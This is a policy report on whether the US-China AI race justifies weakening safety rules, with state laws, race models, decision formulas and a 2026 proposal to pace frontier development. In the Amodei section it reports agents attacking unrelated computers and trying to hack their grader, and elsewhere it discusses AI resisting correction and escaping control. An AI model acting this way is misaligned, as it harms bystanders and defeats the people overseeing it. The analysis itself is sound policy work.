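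A stricter rule would make developers slow down or stop until the danger fell below a set level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that must meet a ceiling on the monthly chance of a catastrophe. If the company puts all its compute into safety research, it halves the risk every 2.9 months and needs at least 17.2 months to comply. The pacing proposal that the paper examines includes an estimate that a rival would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. The 17.2-month figure depends on how productive safety research is, which is very uncertain. Still, supporters of such a ceiling could not say that it would delay development by only a few days, so they would have to argue that avoiding the catastrophe is worth more than keeping the lead.

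### The $600 billion estimate

The trade association CCIA has published a much larger estimate of the cost of state AI laws. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) forecasts how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode those laws.

About $39 billion of the total is savings on consultants, lawyers and other contractors. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on them over ten years. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and CCIA assumes, without giving evidence, that preemption would raise AI use by 20%. It multiplies the two to get a gain of 3%, then takes 3% of the $1.3 trillion.

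The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035. It multiplies the extra output by 17.3%, the usual ratio of federal revenue to GDP, and credits the entire gain to preemption. That would be correct only if state laws kept AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. If state laws prevented a tenth of the gain, the same method would give $56 billion.

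Even that could be too much. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when states were free to regulate AI. Unless the forecast assumed that Congress would soon preempt state laws, the 1.5% is an estimate of what AI would add without preemption.

In May 2025, the same CCIA economist had estimated the gain at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules*. He had assumed a larger effect on workers' productivity than in his later estimate, which raised the savings on contractors, and had used a Goldman Sachs growth forecast, which lowered the tax revenue. His total more than doubled within six months, although he had no new measurement of how much state laws slow the adoption of AI.

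CCIA may be right that differing state laws delay products and raise legal costs. But its calculation covers businesses adopting AI and does not estimate by how many months the laws slow American developers in a race with China.

### China's own rules

In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI chief, wrote that President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not", he added. By then, China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force for about a year and a half.

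The Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. According to Abiri, they require companies to register their algorithms with the authorities, pass a security assessment and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". Separate rules require labels on AI-made media.

These duties have delayed at least one important product. Baidu, a large Chinese technology company, had to wait about six months for regulators to assess its chatbot ERNIE Bot before releasing it to the public. The process then became faster. Eleven companies reportedly had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri says most leading Chinese models completed the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardized.

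Chinese companies must also follow rules, including a pre-release check that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes. China has stayed within several months of the United States despite this check. That is evidence against the claim that any such check would be ruinous, though American developers might have a larger lead if China had been even slower.

People who argue against rules can point to other parts of the same record. The measures apply only to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without approval. Their main purpose is political control, and testing whether a chatbot will criticise the Communist Party doesn't show whether it could help someone build a weapon. Beijing also softened its first draft, dropping a general licensing requirement and a clause that demanded accurate output. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites,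 calls the Chinese approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. China seems to have relaxed the procedures its companies found slowest, as American opponents of regulation recommend, but it kept the content rules its leaders cared about most.

### The best case against the rules

Uncertainty about what the law requires gives critics of AI regulation a better argument than the cost of paperwork does. The first version of the RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Rinehart objected that a company could pass an independent audit and still break this ban. Fines started at 5% of the model's compute cost and rose to 15%, or $15 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A cautious company might hold a model back for weeks while its lawyers debated what "unreasonable" meant, and an estimate of compliance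 hours would not include that delay.

Governor Kathy Hochul partly agreed. When she signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In response, New York kept the law but made it clearer. The amended version limits fines to fixed sums and bars private lawsuits under the Act.

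The effect on small firms is a fair objection to broad AI laws. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would cut 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output from the state's economy. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection. Frontier laws could still affect small firms through their suppliers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which companies build products on a larger provider's AI model. An overly strict minimum safety standard can drive the provider out of the market, and its customers would then have to find another AI model.

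Critics also worry that research will move elsewhere. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, called the original RAISE bill unworkable for the open-source developers it covered. It warned that companies might move laboratories out of New York or stop working with the state's universities. Moving a laboratory to Texas would hurt New York without weakening the United States in its race with China, but ending a useful collaboration could reduce the country's total research.

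The combined effect of many rules is harder to dismiss, because supporters can defend each new rule as a delay of only a few days. Under the same illustrative assumptions, ten rules that each add 1% to costs would delay a developer by about a month. New York has already added fees and a disclosure statement to what California requires, and its regulator may consider further reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fixed compute thresholds would also cover more companies over time. A developer that trains a model with 10^25 operations and triples its compute every year will pass 10^26 in about two years.

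So far, however, the two main state laws, California's and New York's, have become more alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the changes may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The deadlines for reporting an incident still differ, but a company that meets New York's 72-hour limit also meets California's 15-day limit. Compliance would be more complicated if a third state defined an incident differently.

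Critics often use Europe as their main example of what happens when rules accumulate. Abiri relies on the law professor Anu Bradford, who grants that digital rules impose real costs there but blames Europe's technology gap mostly on weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Her view fits the timing in frontier AI, where American companies were well ahead of European ones before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025.

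### Could rules speed things up?

Autumn Dorsey argues that regulation would make Americans more willing to use AI, but her argument applies only partly to frontier safety laws. A hospital that could read a developer's published test results might need less time to decide whether to buy the developer's product. But SB 53 is about rare catastrophes, and a hospital is more likely to worry about wrong diagnoses and leaked records. Rules on accuracy and privacy would probably increase adoption more, but they are also the most likely to burden small firms.

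There is better evidence that rules increase work on safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle the harms of AI, found that employees often cite current or expected regulation to persuade their managers to pay for this work. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, says that a company that takes safety seriously can lose the market to one that skips steps. A minimum standard reduces that disadvantage, but only among companies that the law covers, and a Chinese developer that never releases its model in New York or California is outside both states' laws.

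Clear rules may also save time by replacing improvised ones. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, used its export control powers to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI law, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. SB 53 would not have let California do the same. LawAI concluded that Congress should write a framework for such cases, so that developers would know in advance what could lead the government to stop a release.

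## When would a race justify lower safety standards?

A race justifies lowering a safety standard only if the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of disaster. Researchers have modelled that choice mathematically since at least 2013. In their models, rivalry tempts both sides to take risks, but the results differ on whether a larger lead, or better knowledge of the rival, makes the race safer.

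### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

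Each team values its own safe success at 1, another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can still win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and a win on those terms is worth about *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The two options are equally good when

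*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/*e* without tempting the other team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

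The paper's formulas give the chances of disaster below, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. These are for µ = 2, which means the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
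| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows µ or *e* for AI, so these figures can't forecast the risk, but they show what affects it. More enmity raises the risk in almost every case. More teams usually raise it too, because each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

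If Senator Chris Murphy is right that the big American companies are mainly racing one another, the race has many more than two competitors. A standard that bound all the American companies would stop them from dropping precautions to compete with each other, although it could not bind Chinese companies.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions, and public leaderboards and government tests now give both countries that knowledge. But teams can be safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42% chance of disaster, compared with 56% if each knows only its own.

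### What later models changed

In the original model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one country's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 88% if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, cutting corners gains a country very little, so both countries are careful.

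Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. Countries that learn they are far apart tend to compete less hard, while countries that learn they are close cut their precautions. In the paper's main example, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. This is a problem for people who say that a lead of a few months will decide everything, because they are describing a race with a high *m*, where a lead is most valuable but the temptation to take risks is also greatest.

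The paper illustrates this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The United States tested one in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried about an earlier calculation that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb had driven much of the hurry. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

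The Americans also overestimated their rival in the missile race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they don't show how often countries make this mistake. But they are a reason to check how close a rival is before taking risks to beat it.

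*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two countries gradually learn about a technology, and at each step they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. If they wait long enough, they learn to make the technology both safe and effective. In the model, a disaster is always worse than losing the race.

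In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. A country that is behind may deploy a powerful AI system it barely understands, because that is its only good chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. This happens when enmity is high and the country behind is still capable enough for the gamble to work. If it is very far behind, it usually doesn't take the gamble.

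China is only months behind, so it would count as capable. Whether it would gamble depends on how Beijing would view an American victory. A wider American lead always helps in the two-team formula above, but here it could make China either give up or take more risks.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can increase the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, both countries deploy their most powerful version if the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above that, the country behind waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer but would lead both countries to deploy. When enmity is high, they may already be deploying, so safer technology is more likely to reduce the total risk. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in their model.

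### Putting numbers on one country's choice

An official deciding whether to keep a particular standard needs a simpler comparison. Let *p* be the country's chance of winning, *d* the risk of disaster if it wins, and *d*′ the risk if its rival wins. Count a safe win as 1, a disaster as 0 and a safe win by the rival as *r*. The country can then expect

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*′)*r*.

Lowering the standard raises the chance of winning by Δ*p* and the risk of disaster after a win by Δ*d*. If the rival changes nothing, this pays only if

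Δ*p*[(1 − *d*) − (1 − *d*′)*r*] > Δ*d*(*p* + Δ*p*).

The left side is the benefit of winning more often, and the right side is the added danger, which the country faces whenever it wins, even if it would have won anyway.

Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and could raise it to 75% by lowering its standards. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 5% whoever wins, and that a safe Chinese win is worth half as much as a safe American one. The left side is then 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.475), or about 0.024. Dividing by 0.75 gives the most added risk the United States should accept, about 3.2 percentage points. The table changes one assumption at a time.

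| Assumption | Most added disaster risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.2 points |
| A safe Chinese win is as bad as a disaster (*r* = 0) | 6.3 points |
| A safe Chinese win is nearly as good as an American one (*r* = 0.9) | 0.6 points |
| China would be much more careless (*d*′ = 0.3) | 4.0 points |
| The country choosing is behind (*p* = 0.3) | 6.8 points |

The last row shows that a country with a 30% chance of winning can accept about twice as much added risk as one with a 70% chance. The country that is ahead has more to lose, because it would probably have won without taking the risk. A shortcut may therefore be a mistake for the United States even if China would take it.

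The same rule applies to small changes. Suppose a reporting law delays American developers by three days, and repealing it would raise the country's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. The tenth of a point is a guess, because nobody has measured how such delays affect the chance of winning. Under the first set of assumptions, repeal would be justified only if the law lowered the risk of disaster by less than about 0.07 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1,500. Many safety standards could lower the risk by at least that much, but a law that only made companies publish what they already publish might not.

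### What if China replies?

The example so far assumes that China keeps its standards unchanged. Now suppose that either country can lower its standards, which raises its chance of winning by five percentage points and the risk of disaster if it wins by two. If both do so, their chances of winning return to 70% and 30%. The table shows the expected value for the United States, on the scale where a safe American win is 1 and a disaster is 0.

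| | China keeps its standards | China lowers its standards |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps its standards | 0.808 | 0.780 |
| United States lowers its standards | 0.816 | 0.791 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets a better result by lowering its standards. The same is true for China if it values a safe American win half as much as its own. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries end up worse off if both lower their standards than if neither does. The United States gets 0.791 instead of 0.808, since neither country is more likely to win and both are more dangerous.

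If the shortcut added five points of risk instead of two, the United States would do better to keep its standards whatever China did, but China would still gain by lowering its own.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing completely. They assume that racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Let *C* be the harm of a catastrophe, measured against the benefit of a safe win. For two equally capable countries in a fairly predictable race where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results:

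- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

In the decision rule, these thresholds correspond to *r* values of about 0.61 and 0.90. If one country is so far ahead that it would win 90% of the time when both act alike, there is also a range, from about 1 to 3.7, in which the leader pauses and the country behind races.

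Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. The paper's model shows how bad a catastrophe would have to look to governments for a ban to serve their own interests. It doesn't show that a ban is in each country's interest now, and the paper says the room for one currently appears limited.

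*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns against expecting the size of a disaster to restrain anyone, because a catastrophe that would strike both sides cancels out of their calculations. The decision rule gives the same answer. If a country cannot affect the risk (Δ*d* is zero) and both sides' AI is equally dangerous, any better chance of winning is worth taking, however large the danger. A country has a selfish reason to hold back only if its own haste makes a disaster more likely, so the danger will not deter officials who think that catastrophe depends on luck or entirely on what China does.

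Real countries can also watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published soon after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, models this with two companies that can change speed at any time. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can. There is no danger until AI gets ahead of that knowledge, after which a disaster that ends both companies' profits could happen at any time. "Pacing" means developing AI no faster than safety knowledge advances.

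If the danger is low, the companies cannot sustain pacing. If it is high, all-out racing is unstable because a company gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. Between these levels, both racing and pacing are stable. In one example from that middle range, two equal companies each get 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing and 0.345 from racing. A company slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it prefers to race.

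If the contest with China falls within this middle range, believing that China will race no matter what can itself cause a race. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and the competitors are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a company that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

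The leading country might also share other discoveries with the country behind if that country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, an arrangement that Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes. Such a deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side would lose something by breaking it.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. It might lose the race, it might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether.

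The first danger is that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The decision rule already includes this danger, but it leaves out the second, which is that a race could make war more likely. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might lead a weaker nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Governments also can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so both sides might believe that they would win a war. If one thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might attack first.

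Rendall and colleagues admit there are reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But even a small added risk of war matters. In the earlier example, the United States gained a little under 0.009 by lowering its standards while China did nothing. An added one-percentage-point risk of a war as bad as an AI disaster would cancel more than 90% of that gain.

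The third danger is that developers build a superintelligence and fail to give it the goals they intended. It might then resist correction and harm people while pursuing other goals. Racing leaves less time for the research that could prevent this, and makes countries less willing to share what they learn. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

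The paper quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". Schmidt and Wang had spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China. The three compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the decision rule, someone who believes the slogan gives a rival's safe win a negative value. If that value is −0.5, the most added risk worth accepting rises from 3.2 points to 9.5.

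Countries can also reduce the third danger without slowing down. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The finding that safer technology can encourage reckless deployment is a reason for some caution, but it matters less if both countries would deploy anyway.

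### The case for a careful leader

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing. He shared much of the worry about losing control of AI, but concluded that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" could use some of it to get safety right, while one with a rival just behind it might have to rush through the most dangerous stage.

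He also thought that a lead of months could become decisive once AI was improving itself. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for safety rules and limits on its spread. He feared that without an American lead, superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a related argument that democracies need better models than China's and might turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

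The two-team formula supports part of this. The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. Someone who expects China to be careless has another reason to want the United States to win.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going well. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or collapse without causing unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also give power to a dictator at home. And the government would have to want to use its lead to work on safety. They doubt the administration would, because it has talked of global AI dominance and, in their view, shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

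Even if Aschenbrenner is right about all of this, his argument is a poor reason to lower safety standards. He values a lead partly because the country can use the extra time for safety work. A government that won't give up three days of its lead, or even a month, never gets that benefit. His argument better supports export controls or faster permits for power lines, though export controls could backfire if they made China more hostile.

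*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* traces the disagreement to whether people will be able to control superintelligence. People who think its makers can control it worry most about who builds it, while those who think nobody can control it see little point in building it first. The decision rule's result depends heavily on this question. If the first set of assumptions is changed so that either country's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, the most added risk worth accepting falls from 3.2 points to 0.3, because a disaster would usually keep the winner from benefiting.

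The value of a rival's safe win is partly a moral question. If a Chinese victory meant permanent worldwide dictatorship, it might be nearly as bad as extinction, and some people would consider it worse. If it meant that China had better AI for a few years, it would be much closer in value to an American victory, because the United States could recover. For example, the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union put the world's first into orbit in October 1957.

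The answer also depends on whose interests count. For someone who cared equally about people everywhere and thought both governments would use AI equally well, *r* would be 1, and with equal disaster risks no increase in danger would be justified. An American official has special duties to Americans and good reasons to prefer a democracy's victory, so *r* will be lower for her. But people in countries that are unlikely to win, such as Brazil and Kenya, would bear part of the risk she chose.

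### Which inputs are unknown?

Surveys give some idea of the risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys in which typical estimates of the chance of human extinction were around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and because they concern AI in general, they don't show how the risk would differ between an American and a Chinese developer.

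It is even harder to estimate how much a particular standard lowers the risk. A test might catch or miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this reduction in risk, though it matters as much to the decision as the number of days the test takes.

The chance of winning is also uncertain. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no finish line, in which case "winning" has no clear meaning. If a decisive breakthrough is close, both a short delay and a single careless release could matter a great deal.

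China's response may be the least certain input. In the example above, lowering standards helped the United States if China did nothing and hurt it if China followed. Suppose the chance is *q* that China lowers its standards only if the United States does so first. The expected gain to the United States from lowering its standards is then about 0.009 × (1 − *q*) − 0.017 × *q*, which is negative if *q* is above about one in three. If China would lower its standards anyway, the United States would do better to lower its own too, as long as the added risk stayed small.

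The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment. That ranking depends on assumptions about nearly all of these unknowns. It could be right for a system with a large military benefit and little chance of causing a catastrophe. Justifying it for a superintelligence that its makers might not be able to control would require much better evidence about the added risk than anyone has published.

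## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The United States could probably give up about three months of AI progress and keep most of its lead. A slowdown of a year or two, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks could make AI much safer, would probably use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the lead grew first.

Amodei described the idea of using part of a lead to work on safety well before he wanted to act on it. In an early 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if American safety laws slowed American companies "absolutely correct". But he also worried that if the two countries were evenly matched, neither would have a reason to stop. His solution was a large lead, since a country that was two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18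 months ahead. He wanted to create that lead through export controls rather than by speeding up, which would leave less time to be careful.

Dario Amodei was not yet asking anyone to slow down. He told people who wanted a pause that they first had to find evidence of danger strong enough to convince two rival superpowers. In January 2026 he still thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

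### What Amodei asked for

By September Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

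He was not the first to ask. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, Amodei among them, had already signed a letter calling for an international effort to pace AI development. His essay added a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
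2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that the steps did not have to come strictly in that order. The first makes the others easier to check, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside the company can see what it is training. The second would require an exemption from antitrust law, and the third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

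He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not ending training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak models of the time. But he now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's condition for a slowdown as follows: democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei expected those projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and thought that even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to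 act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) describes protecting the lead as his precondition for slowing down.

Amodei accepts the first two premises of the China argument, that China is close and that it matters who leads. But he uses them to decide how long a slowdown can last, while most people who make the argument use them to rule one out.

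### How long a pause can the lead pay for?

Let *L* be the lead in months, *t* the months of progress that American developers give up, and *k* the share of Chinese progress that depends on copying American work. While the Americans stand still, China advances by (1 − *k*)*t* months, so the lead left is

*L* − (1 − *k*)*t*.

The table starts from a US lead of seven months, near the middle of recent estimates. If the United States pauses for three months and *k* is 0.4, China gains 1.8 months and the United States is still 5.2 months ahead. Working at half speed for six months has the same effect as pausing for three.

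| Share of Chinese progress that depends on copying | Lead left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | Pause that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −5.0 | 7 months |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 | 11.7 months |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 23.3 months |

Amodei's condition allows any pause up to the length in the last column, but a pause that long would leave the two countries level, which is the situation he had warned about in 2025. In his earlier example, the United States gave up a quarter of its lead. A quarter of a seven-month lead is about seven and a half weeks, which would allow a pause of almost three months if *k* is 0.4.

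With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause for a year without falling behind only if copying accounted for at least 42% of Chinese progress, and for two years only if it accounted for at least 71%. At those minimums, the United States would have no lead left when the pause ended. The longer slowdown that Amodei thinks would be most useful therefore depends on a bigger lead or an agreement with China, both of which he asked for.

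The starting figure is uncertain too. If the lead is only four months, the same three-month pause leaves 2.2 months. A cautious government would plan for the smaller lead and end the pause well before that lead ran out.

### Would China slow down too?

Nobody has measured *k*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much China relies on American progress. It draws on an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Judging by how AI abilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by 6.5 months.

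The article's author suspects that copying as a whole is worth slightly more. Chinese developers can buy training data for much less a few months after American companies do, use techniques the Americans have already shown to work, and benefit from stolen secrets. The author compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream.

These estimates are in months, while *k* is a share, so converting one into the other requires an assumption about how long the gain took. If Chinese developers gained the 6.5 months over one year's progress, copying accounted for 54% of that progress; if they gained them over two years, it accounted for 27%. The 6.5-month estimate is rough and based on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. Chan, who told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, would presumably choose a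 lower figure.

The share would also change during a pause. At first, Chinese developers, seven months behind, would still have better American models to learn from, so a short pause might hardly slow them. As they caught up, they would have less to copy, and to move ahead they would have to make the next advance themselves with far less compute. China would therefore find it easier to catch up than to take the lead. This would reassure people who fear a long Chinese lead more than those who, like Amodei in 2025, mostly fear a tie.

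American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences keep working, *k* will fall and each month of pause will shorten the lead by more, but the lead should be longer to begin with. If ending all copying raised the lead to 13 months, a six-month pause would leave seven months, compared with 3.4 in the table.

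How far a slowdown would set the United States back also depends on its form. If the government limited companies' compute, they would lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. On IFP's figures, halving American compute would set the country back a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, so the same cut would mean a delay of 3.6 to 7.2 months, which at the top of the range would erase a seven-month lead.

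Companies could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer to release finished models. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve America's real lead and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from while American work continued. But delaying releases would do little about the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay. OpenAI's agents attacked other computers during a training run, according to The New Indian Express, so a later release date would not have stopped them. Nor would a delay address the danger of AI helping to build its successor, because that work happens inside the company.

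A slowdown could even speed up China's progress if customers, researchers or chips moved there. ChinaTalk argues that sales lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Chips are a bigger worry because, if American developers bought fewer of them, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to press for sales to China. A pause combined with looser export controls could shrink the American lead by much more than the formula suggests.

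China would therefore probably neither continue at full speed, as is commonly claimed, nor stop when the United States did, as some hope. Its response matters little for a pause of about three months, because even if China did not slow down at all (*k* = 0), the United States would keep four months of its seven-month lead.

### Making the lead bigger first

Four months before Amodei's essay, his company, Anthropic, published *2028* (2026), a plan for widening the lead. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once. According to the paper, China has stayed close partly through talent, but mostly through smuggled chips, restricted chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, and distillation. Anthropic wanted Washington to block all three and to promote exports of American AI.

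The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls, and China will not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies have time to settle the rules for AI and more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on safety. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and army and sells them cheaply around the world.

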